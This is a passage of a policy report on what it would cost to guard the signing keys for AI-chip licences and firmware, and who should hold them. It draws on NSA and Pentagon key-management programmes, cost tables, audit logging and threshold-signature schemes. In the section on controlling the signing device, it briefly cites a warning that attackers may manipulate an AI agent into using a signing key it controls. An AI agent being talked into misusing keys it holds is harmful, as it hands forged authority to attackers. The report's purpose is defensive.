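The KMI rows total about $877 million, and adding the NSA's $702.7 million gives about $1.58 billion. This is still a partial total because it excludes the Navy, the Marine Corps and the civilian departments. Some spending may also be counted twice, because the NSA's operation and support figure covers work in that phase regardless of who paid for it, and so may include money from the military services. To limit this overlap, the table leaves out the services' operating budgets, including the $7.4 million the U.S. Army spent operating its EKMS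 equipment in fiscal 2016. Overlap in procurement is less likely because the NSA's procurement line is zero.

Much of this spending has no equivalent in a chip scheme. From fiscal 2014 to 2016, the U.S. Air Force budgeted $30.8 million to develop what it calls the "last mile", the route from a COMSEC account to the machine that uses the key. A signing key never travels that route, and although the chips need licences, an ordinary internet connection can deliver them.

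### A closer comparison: the Pentagon's certificates

The Defense Department's public-key infrastructure (PKI), which issues certificates, resembles chip licensing more closely than KMI does. It checks each request and signs the answer with a well-guarded private key. Some of its certificates are for signing software.

PKI Increment 2 brought this service to the military's Secret network and extended it to more machines. In its 2016 report, the Department of Defense estimated the programme's life-cycle cost at $531.3 million in then-year dollars, or $499.5 million in 2015 dollars. The deflator was about 97.3 in 2015, so the 2015-dollar figure is about $680 million in early 2026 prices. The total includes tokens and card readers for users, but not Increment 1, which had already built a certificate system for the unclassified network.

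The requirements give an idea of what the money buys:

- The system has to issue a certificate within 30 seconds and be available 99.9% of the time, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year.
- If someone reports a stolen private key, the system must make a new list of revoked certificates available within six hours.
- It has to be able to revoke 10,000 certificates in a single request.
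- For the most trusted certificates, it has to keep records for 20 years and six months.

A chip licensing authority would want most of these as well. But it might need to revoke far more than 10,000 at a time if someone stole a key that a whole batch of chips trusted.

Operation and support make up 54% of PKI's cost, compared with 23% of KMI's. The department capped PKI's operation and support costs at an average of $29.6 million a year in 2015 dollars for 2019 to 2028, or about $40 million in early 2026 prices. This cap is probably the most useful number in either report for estimating the yearly cost of a signing service. There is no matching figure for KMI because its report doesn't say how many years its operation and support costs cover. If they cover ten years, the average is about $16 million a year in then-year dollars.

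PKI's totals need the same caution as KMI's. The 2016 estimate was slightly below the "original" one, but the department had set that original in 2015, after an earlier estimate left out the required ten years of sustainment. In a 2012 review of 16 federal programmes, GAO had found the same fault elsewhere and judged only one cost estimate fully reliable. PKI's development costs had already grown by a third from the 2015 baseline, in 2015 dollars, but a lower forecast for operating costs kept the total from rising.

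The part of PKI that serves machines also had security gaps despite the money spent, so a custodian of governance keys might have to pay more for better protection.

### The cost per chip

KMI's $702.7 million comes to about $703 per chip if spread over 1 million chips, or about $70 if spread over 10 million. Adjusted for inflation, the total is $950 million, or $950 and $95 per chip. The partial total that includes Army and Air Force spending comes to about $1,580 and $158 per chip.

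Data-centre AI chips typically sell for tens of thousands of dollars. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the $703 would add 2.3% to the cost and the $70 would add 0.2%. An AI company would hardly notice the smaller amount, and the larger one looks affordable for a scheme that governments considered important.

But dividing by the number of chips shows only how much owners would have to contribute per chip, not how the total cost would change with more chips. KMI's costs depend mainly on its software, its central sites and the number of accounts. The cost of a signing service would depend even less on the number of chips, because each extra signature costs almost nothing.

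The cost per chip also depends on how long the service runs. If 10 million chips were in use at any time and owners replaced them every five years, a 15-year service would cover 30 million chips, and KMI's $702.7 million would come to about $23 per chip.

### A cost range for a signing service

Another approach is to estimate the cost from the bottom up. The example service runs for ten years, signing firmware at occasional ceremonies and signing licences around the clock. The low case is a modest service run by one government, and the high case is a service that expects determined attacks by foreign intelligence agencies.

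Staff are the easiest item to price. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees to write the rules, process licence applications and find unlicensed exporters. It puts their pay and benefits at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031.

The number of employees depends mostly on how many posts must be staffed around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours and one employee might work 1,750, so each post takes five people. The low case has two people on duty at each of two sites, which takes 20 employees. Another 20 would do engineering, security, user support and management. The high case has four people on duty at each of four sites, which takes 80 employees, plus 70 others.

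In the table, only CBO's $240,000 and the high software cost come from published figures. The high software cost is roughly PKI's development spending, expressed in early 2026 prices. All the other inputs are illustrative assumptions, not taken from any budget or supplier.

| Item | Low case | Ten-year cost | High case | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building sites | 2 at $10 million | $20 million | 4 at $40 million | $160 million |
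| Running sites | $1 million per site a year | $20 million | $3 million per site a year | $120 million |
| Staff | 40 people | $96 million | 150 people | $360 million |
| Equipment | 3 sets at $2 million, replaced once | $12 million | 5 sets at $10 million, replaced once | $100 million |
| Software | Adapted commercial products | $20 million | Mostly purpose-built | $240 million |
| Outside audits and mock attacks | $1 million a year | $10 million | $5 million a year | $50 million |
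| Total | | $178 million | | $1,030 million |

Each case includes one set of equipment per site and one more for a test system identical to the live one. KMI struggled to maintain such a test system.

Once the sites are open, staff, premises and audits cost about $12.6 million a year in the low case and $53 million in the high case. PKI's cap of about $40 million falls between the two, which is some reassurance that the assumptions aren't absurd. Spread over 10 million chips, the ten-year totals are about $18 a chip in the low case and $103 in the high case.

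The number of signatures has surprisingly little effect on cost. The most demanding embedded design needs about 39,000 signatures a second for 10 million chips. If a hardware security module makes 1,000 signatures a second and costs $50,000, each site needs 39 modules, which cost about $2 million. That is a fifth of the equipment budget per site in the high case and a tiny part of the total cost.

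Staffing costs affect the total much more, and $240,000 per person may be too low for specialists. CBO expects another bill, H.R. 7003, to cost about $10 million a year once the government has hired up to 25 export-control experts, or $400,000 per expert, including the administrative cost of some reports. At that rate, the low case rises to $242 million and the high case to $1.27 billion.

Human review of licence requests would cost more than everything else. Spending one minute on each monthly renewal for 10 million chips would take 2 million hours a year, or about 1,140 employees working 1,750 hours each. At $240,000 per employee, that would cost about $274 million a year, or $2.7 billion over ten years. The estimates therefore assume that officials approve owners and software handles renewals.

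Political distrust could also raise the cost. If five governments each built their own low-case version instead of sharing a service, they would spend $890 million in total. They might share some software, but not staff or sites, because the purpose of the arrangement would be to keep those separate.

The range also excludes the cost of the circuits inside the chips, data centre inspections, lawsuits, and compensation for owners whose chips stop working by mistake. Somebody would have to pay for these, though they are costs of chip governance more than of key custody.

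### Whether KMI is an upper or a lower bound

The total cost of protecting US government keys is clearly higher than $702.7 million. The Army's equipment plans alone exceed that figure, and custodians' pay over a decade probably would too. The figure also understates the price of the NSA's key custody because it leaves out most of the people who hold the keys.

A governance signing service could cost less or more than KMI. KMI had to develop its own key processor and user token, make many types of key, deliver them to hundreds of accounts and work alongside an older system for years. A signing service could avoid most of this, so the low case is less than a fifth of KMI's $950 million in early 2026 prices. But KMI could use the NSA's buildings, its cleared workforce and the military services' equipment budgets. A new international body would have none of these, and the high case is slightly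 above KMI's cost.

A modest national service would probably cost several times less than KMI, and an ambitious one about as much. Custody on this scale would be a small expense for an industry that sold millions of AI chips. But with only 100,000 chips under licence, even the low case would come to $1,780 a chip, so a pilot scheme would look expensive however well it was run.

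## Which NSA practices suit chip governance keys

Protecting a governance key well would cost little compared with the chips it controls. Choosing the procedures and the custodian is harder. Nobody appears to have proposed KMI or EKMS as the model for AI chip keys. The published chip designs name possible key holders, such as a regulator or a group of states, but give little detail on how those holders would manage the keys. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists forged licences as a major enforcement risk and calls for secure key management. In a December 2024 report on chip mechanisms, the Washington think tank CNAS cited the NSA's Clipper programme as a cautionary case.

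The comparison in this table is therefore original, and its ratings are judgements that no source has made or tested.

| NSA practice | Theft | Unauthorised use | Loss | Refusal to sign | For a governance key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person integrity | Stops a lone insider | Stops a lone insider if the signing device enforces it | Little effect | Makes it easier, since either person can block | Keep, preferably as a threshold |
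| Separate ordering and generation | Little effect | Strong | Little effect | Makes it easier, since either office can block | Keep |
| Central records of keys | Reveal a missing device but not a copy | No effect | Reveal a missing backup | No effect | Keep, but add a log of signatures |
| Outside audit | Weak | Strong if auditors check signatures | Strong if auditors test backups | Exposes it but can't cure it | Keep, but check different things |
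| Witnessed destruction | Protects retired keys | Protects retired keys | Dangerous if chips still need the key | No effect | Keep for rare occasions |
| Compromise reporting | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Speeds up replacement | No effect unless refusals count as incidents | Keep, with a wider definition |
| Supersession | Strong if chips can reject the old key | Strong if chips can reject the old key | Strong if chips can accept a new key | Lets another custodian take over if chips accept its key | Design it into the chip |

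### What a chip scheme can leave out

A chip needs only a public key, so a chip scheme can do without nearly all of the NSA's couriers, encrypted packages, fill devices and accounts, and without the reserve stocks that Walker and Whitworth photographed. The exception is any secret that each chip shares with the issuer, like the backup keys in Petrie's off-switch design. The NSA's methods of delivering encrypted keys would suit those secrets well.

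The public key still needs protection against substitution, especially at the factory. *A Profile for U.S. Federal Cryptographic Key Management Systems* (Barker, Smid and Branstad, 2015) sets out the civilian government's rules for such keys, which it calls trust anchors. A federal system may rely on a trust anchor only if the organisation behind it is trustworthy and has an acceptable security policy. Someone must also have confirmed where the key came from and that nobody has altered it.

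For an international scheme, Aarne and Petrie suggest having a representative of each major bloc watch production and testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000, chosen at random. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

### Controlling the signing device

A hardware security module can enforce two-person control by signing only after two people have logged in. For firmware, the second person should also check what the module is about to sign, just as the Navy expects both people to be able to recognise an incorrect procedure. Two teams could do this by compiling the firmware from source code on separate machines and comparing the hashes. If the build is repeatable and the hashes differ, someone has changed the code or tampered with a machine. The check might take days, which is acceptable for a quarterly update.

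Licences are issued too often for this, so the module has to sign them on instructions from software. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) warns that if hardware stops attackers from reading an AI agent's signing key but nothing checks the agent's requests, they will try to "convince the agent to invoke the key". Licensing software has a similar weakness, whether or not it uses AI.

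The NSA's separation of key ordering from key generation suits chip governance keys. In KMI, a person with the right role orders a key and the central system produces it. The Unmitigated Risk blog post *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* describes a similar division for a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that signs certificates. One program checks the applicant's identity and the rules, then signs an approval. Another holds the private key and signs the certificate. Each program runs in its own enclave, an isolated part of a processor that can prove which software it is running. Staff can therefore change the rules without changing the program that holds the key.

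In a chip scheme, the licensing office might approve an owner for 5,000 chips and sign that approval with its own key. The signing module would check the approval, count the licences it had issued to that owner and refuse the 5,001st in any 30-day period. A single daily limit across all owners would work less well. If the module normally signed 333,000 licences a day and the limit was 400,000, an intruder could add 20,000 forged licences without reaching it.

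Dividing the work this way makes refusal easier, because the licensing office and the people who run the module can each stop a licence.

### Logging signatures

A list of everything a governance key has signed would be more useful to its custodian than an inventory of keys, because an inventory can't show that an intruder in the licensing computers is using the key to sign forged licences.

The signing module can add an entry to a log before it releases each signature. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry changes all the later hashes. If the custodian sends the latest hash to several outside organisations every day, those organisations will notice any rewriting of the log. At an assumed 500 bytes per entry, 333,000 licences a day would take up about 61 gigabytes a year. The entries would reveal how many chips each company runs, so the custodian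 could show them only to auditors and publish just the hashes.

A thief with a copy of the key can sign licences elsewhere, and the log won't record them. Inspectors could look for these licences by reading the licences on a random sample of running chips and checking them against the log. If they found a valid licence that wasn't in the log, they would know something was wrong. If 1% of the chips had forged licences, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. This wouldn't catch smuggled chips in places inspectors don't know about.

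Designers could also have chips reject any licence that lacks a second signature from the organisation that keeps the log. A thief would then need two keys, but the log keeper could stop every chip by refusing to sign.

Logs can also reveal a refusal if they record applications as well as signatures. EKMS accounts send receipts for the keys they get, and a licensing authority could return a signed receipt for each complete application. If the authority then did nothing, the applicant could prove to a court or another government when it had applied. Chandra and colleagues would also soften the effect of a refusal by making any halt "a pause-and-review with due process" instead of an instant kill switch. That would suit a paperwork dispute better than an emergency, and their scheme does not cover catastrophic or irreversible harm.

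The Navy audits each account every 24 months. In that time, an authority with 10 million chips would issue about 243 million licences, so its auditors should use software to compare approvals with signatures every day. They could then use their visits to check what a computer can't check remotely, such as whether the backup keys still work. The auditors should also come from outside the organisation that writes the custodian's rules, whereas the Navy's auditors belong to it.

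### Reporting a compromise and replacing a key

Barker and colleagues count unauthorised use of a key as a compromise, which the COMSEC glossary does not. Including it is essential for a signing key. They also require a recovery plan. Staff must report any detected or suspected compromise, find its cause and extent, limit the exposure, prevent a repetition and return the system to a secure state.

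In the Navy, someone outside the account decides whether an incident has compromised a key. Chip governance should adopt the same rule, since the custodian of a governance key would have even more reason than a ship's crew to play down an incident. But the Navy's reports stay inside the government, while a chip scheme would have to warn chip owners, including foreign ones.

Recovering from theft is harder for a signing key than for a radio key. Even if the custodian stops using the stolen key, chips can't tell the custodian's old signatures from the thief's new ones, because a signature doesn't prove when it was made. The chips have to reject both. With a reliable log, the custodian can then use a new key to re-sign every genuine licence still in force.

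All this assumes that the chips will accept new keys as readily as communications equipment does. They can't if the root public key, on which all their other checks depend, is stored in memory that nobody can change.

#### The NSA's December 2026 advice

On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned about parts that owners may never be able to update and gave advice for national security systems. It advised buyers to require quantum-resistant algorithms for firmware signatures and roots of trust from the start, write that requirement into their contracts, and plan to replace hardware where necessary. It also advised them to make sure that systems have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

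The quantum-resistant algorithms may need replacing too. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a method that weakens the mathematics behind the new signature standard ML-DSA and a related key-exchange standard. The company said the method does not break either standard in practice but left it "somewhat less confident" in both over the long run, Otto reported. A chipmaker that had built ML-DSA permanently into a chip could change the algorithm only by replacing the chip.

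A chip designer needs to plan for stolen keys as well as weak algorithms. A chip can store a 32-byte hash of each public key instead of the key itself, so a root key and four successors would take up only 160 bytes. The custodian would have to keep the five private keys in separate places, or one thief might take them all. Spare keys for the same algorithm don't help if the algorithm is broken, so the chip would also need a second algorithm or room to add one.

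#### Keeping the root key offline

Designers can also routinely supersede the licence key. The root private key stays offline and signs each licence key's certificate, which is valid for perhaps 90 days. The chip checks the certificate with its root public key, then checks the licence with the licence public key in the certificate. Someone who steals the licence key can use it only until the certificate expires, provided the chip has a clock that its owner can't stop. Barker and colleagues recommend limiting how long or how much a key is used because that reduces the harm from an unnoticed theft.

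*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes revocation as necessary to stop a chip designer from abusing its authority to sign firmware. It also suggests that stolen keys need not create permanent vulnerabilities, because revocation is a common feature of cryptographic systems. That is true of a licence key under a replaceable certificate, but not of a root key in permanent memory with no successor.

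#### Destroying a key

Having witnesses watch an old key's destruction matters less once every chip rejects that key, because any surviving copy is then harmless. Before that, witnesses can watch staff erase a module but can't prove that nobody has another copy of the key.

If the custodian destroyed a root key that had no successor, the chips that depend on it could never get another firmware update or a certificate for a new licence key. The custodian should therefore require more people to approve destroying such a key than to approve an ordinary signature.

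### The NSA as custodian

The NSA already has much of what a new custodian would have to build, including secure sites, cleared staff and decades of experience protecting keys from foreign intelligence services. Its central facility renews the keys of secure telephones every year and distributes lists of compromised keys, which is close to what a licensing authority would do. The NSA also has experience with firmware, and published guidance on Secure Boot in December 2025. A new agency might need years to reach the same standard.

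But most of the NSA's experience is in keeping communications keys secret, while a licensing authority would mainly have to control how its own staff and software used a few keys. It would also have to deal with strangers, and the help desk that did poorly in the 2019 KMI test was the one the NSA ran for outside users. Security clearances don't guarantee loyalty. Ronald Pelton spied for the Soviets after working at the NSA. The government could use the NSA's expertise without giving it the keys, by having it evaluate another custodian's equipment and stage mock attacks.

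The most serious objection is that the NSA is also an intelligence agency, and describes its work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. A firmware signing key would be very useful for intelligence, because its holder could sign firmware that copied data from foreign companies' chips. Even licence applications would show who was running how many chips. A foreign buyer would have reason to worry even if they believed every NSA officer was honest, because spying on foreigners is part of the agency's job.

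Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest background checks for connections to national intelligence agencies at factories that make their proposed security processors. An international scheme that applied the same test to its key holders would exclude everyone at the NSA.

Secrecy adds to the distrust. KMI's detailed cybersecurity results are classified, so a foreign government would have to take the NSA's word that a similar system protected its companies' chips.

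The NSA's defenders could reply that another American custodian might not reassure foreigners much. NIST and the Treasury held the Clipper keys, yet American companies still expected foreign customers to refuse the equipment. A president willing to misuse a governance key could give the order to the Commerce Department as easily as to the NSA. The NSA could hold only the licence key, which can stop a chip but can't change its code, and send hashes of its log to foreign witnesses. This would leave much less room for spying, though the NSA could still refuse to sign licences.

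The NSA could sensibly hold the keys for chips in US national security systems, because it already sets cryptographic requirements for those systems and foreign distrust of the agency hardly matters there. It would be a poor choice as sole custodian of the keys for chips sold abroad, because a reasonable buyer could never be sure that it kept its foreign intelligence work separate from its work securing systems.

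Some of the distrust applies to any remote control over chips, whoever holds the key. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, quotes a clause under which the bill doesn't require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center argues that location checks wouldn't be a back door, because the software would be transparent and under the owner's control. That defence wouldn't work for a compulsory operating licence, which is meant to let someone other than the owner stop the chip.

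### A civilian agency or the manufacturer

The Commerce Department is the obvious civilian candidate to hold the keys, since it already handles export licences and NIST is part of it. It could start from the rules that Barker and colleagues wrote for NIST. These require several people to control a certificate authority's keys in high-impact systems, and they allow a private contractor to own and run a key management system for the government. But they cover sensitive unclassified information, so a custodian that expected attacks by foreign intelligence services would need stronger protection.

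If Commerce both approved the owners and ran the signing module, it would lose much of the benefit of separating approval from signing. A contractor or another department could run the module instead. Commerce has no signals intelligence mission and could publish more about its methods than the NSA, but it would be just as exposed to a political order to stop signing.

The manufacturer could start soonest, because it already signs firmware and knows its customers. CNAS (2024) suggested that either the manufacturer or a regulator could supply the periodic licence keys. The manufacturer wants its customers' chips to keep running, so it would probably err towards signing licences it shouldn't. An export-control official may be more cautious, because a chip that reaches the wrong country can cause a scandal and a late licence usually doesn't.

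An outside auditor could reduce the manufacturer's bias by comparing its log with the government's approvals. Firmware would be harder to audit, since a few altered lines of code could weaken the rules on every chip. The government could still order an American manufacturer to stop signing for a foreign customer, so letting the company hold the keys would protect that customer less than it might seem.

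### Three signatures out of five

In a threshold scheme, no custodian can sign or block a signature alone. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a chip accepts a licence or firmware update only if at least three of the five custodians approve it. The five could be a civilian agency, the manufacturer, an auditor and two foreign partners, or they could be five states.

Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance each year of having its key stolen, and a 5% chance of refusing or being unavailable when a signature is due. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that custodians fail independently. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three stolen keys are enough to forge a signature, and three absent or unwilling custodians are enough to block one.

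| Signatures required | Chance in a year that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that a signature is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 23% |

Under the 3-of-5 rule, theft requires at least three of the five keys to leak. The chance of that is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵, or about 0.008%. The same formula with 5% in place of 2% gives the chance of a blocked signature. Compared with a single custodian, the 3-of-5 rule reduces the risk of theft by a factor of about 260 and the risk of a blocked signature by a factor of about 43. Requiring a fourth signature would make theft about 100 times less likely than under the 3-of-5 rule, but a blocked signature about 20 times more likely.

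These low risks depend heavily on the assumption that the custodians are independent. If all five use the same model of signing module, and there is a 1% annual chance that a flaw in it exposes every key, the risk of theft rises from 0.008% to about 1%. Political ties can similarly raise the risk of refusal. If three of the five custodians are allied governments that always act together, they can sign or refuse without the other two, and the risk of a blocked signature returns to 5%. The custodians should therefore have different equipment, employers and governments.

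#### Splitting one key or checking several

The simplest way to apply the rule is to give each custodian a complete key pair and have the chip check three signatures. Another is to split one private key into five shares. Each share is a point on a curve that encodes the key, and any three points determine the curve. In a tiny example, the secret is 7, the curve is 7 + 3x + 2x², and each value is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The first three custodians hold the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 10 and 1. Together they can calculate 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26, which has remainder 7. Two custodians learn nothing about the secret, because every value from 0 to 10 would still fit their points.

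If the custodians reassemble the key to use it, the whole key exists on one machine for a moment, as Clipper keys did on the programming workstation. In a threshold signature, each custodian uses its share to calculate part of the signature, so nobody has to assemble the key.

Split keys are also safer over a long period because the custodians can refresh their shares. They do this by adding a random curve that equals zero at x = 0, which changes every share but not the secret. A thief then has to steal three shares between one refresh and the next. With the same 2% annual risk and yearly refreshes, the chance of a successful theft over ten years is about 0.08%. If the chip instead checks separate signatures with public keys that nobody can replace, stolen keys stay useful, so a thief can collect them slowly and the ten-year chance rises to about 4.6%.

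Some quantum-resistant algorithms make it difficult to split signing among several parties. For firmware, the NSA prefers LMS, which builds signatures from hashes. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) explains that the parties would have to compute these hashes jointly, which would require prohibitive resources. Threshold versions of ML-DSA are still at the research stage.

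LMS also makes backups risky. Each private key contains a limited number of one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. If staff restore an old backup, the module might reuse a one-time key. An LMS key with about a million one-time keys would last for centuries if it signed only firmware updates, but only about three days if it signed four licences a second.

A custodian could avoid the mathematical difficulty by keeping one key in a single module that signs after three people approve. Porechna points out that a thief with three approval keys could get such a module to sign. Her alternative, which she developed at the company EternaX Labs, also requires approvers to combine secret shares, so the approval keys alone are not enough. Her design would still leave the module in one country, whose government could seize it.

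Checking three separate signatures is probably the safest choice now for a firmware root key that has to last for years, if the chip has room for successor keys. This method works with any algorithm and shows which custodians signed.

#### When the custodians are states

Several proposals involve more than one state. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the other party to an international agreement could sign a country's licences. This would make it hard for a country to cheat with its own chips, but it would also let its rival switch them off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes multi-signature control over starting the largest training runs, one of several features that a US-led group of chip-producing states could require.

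Major powers might not accept a simple 3-of-5 rule. Aarne and Petrie expect them to insist on a veto, because a group of other states could otherwise sign firmware that slowed down their chips. But a veto under this rule takes three keys, and a state with three keys could also sign alone. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two major powers could each hold two keys, which is enough to block a signature but not to make one. A fifth member, perhaps a group of smaller countries, would hold the remaining key. Either major power could then block every new licence, so licences would need an equivalent of Aarne and Petrie's provision for extending existing firmware with fewer signatures.
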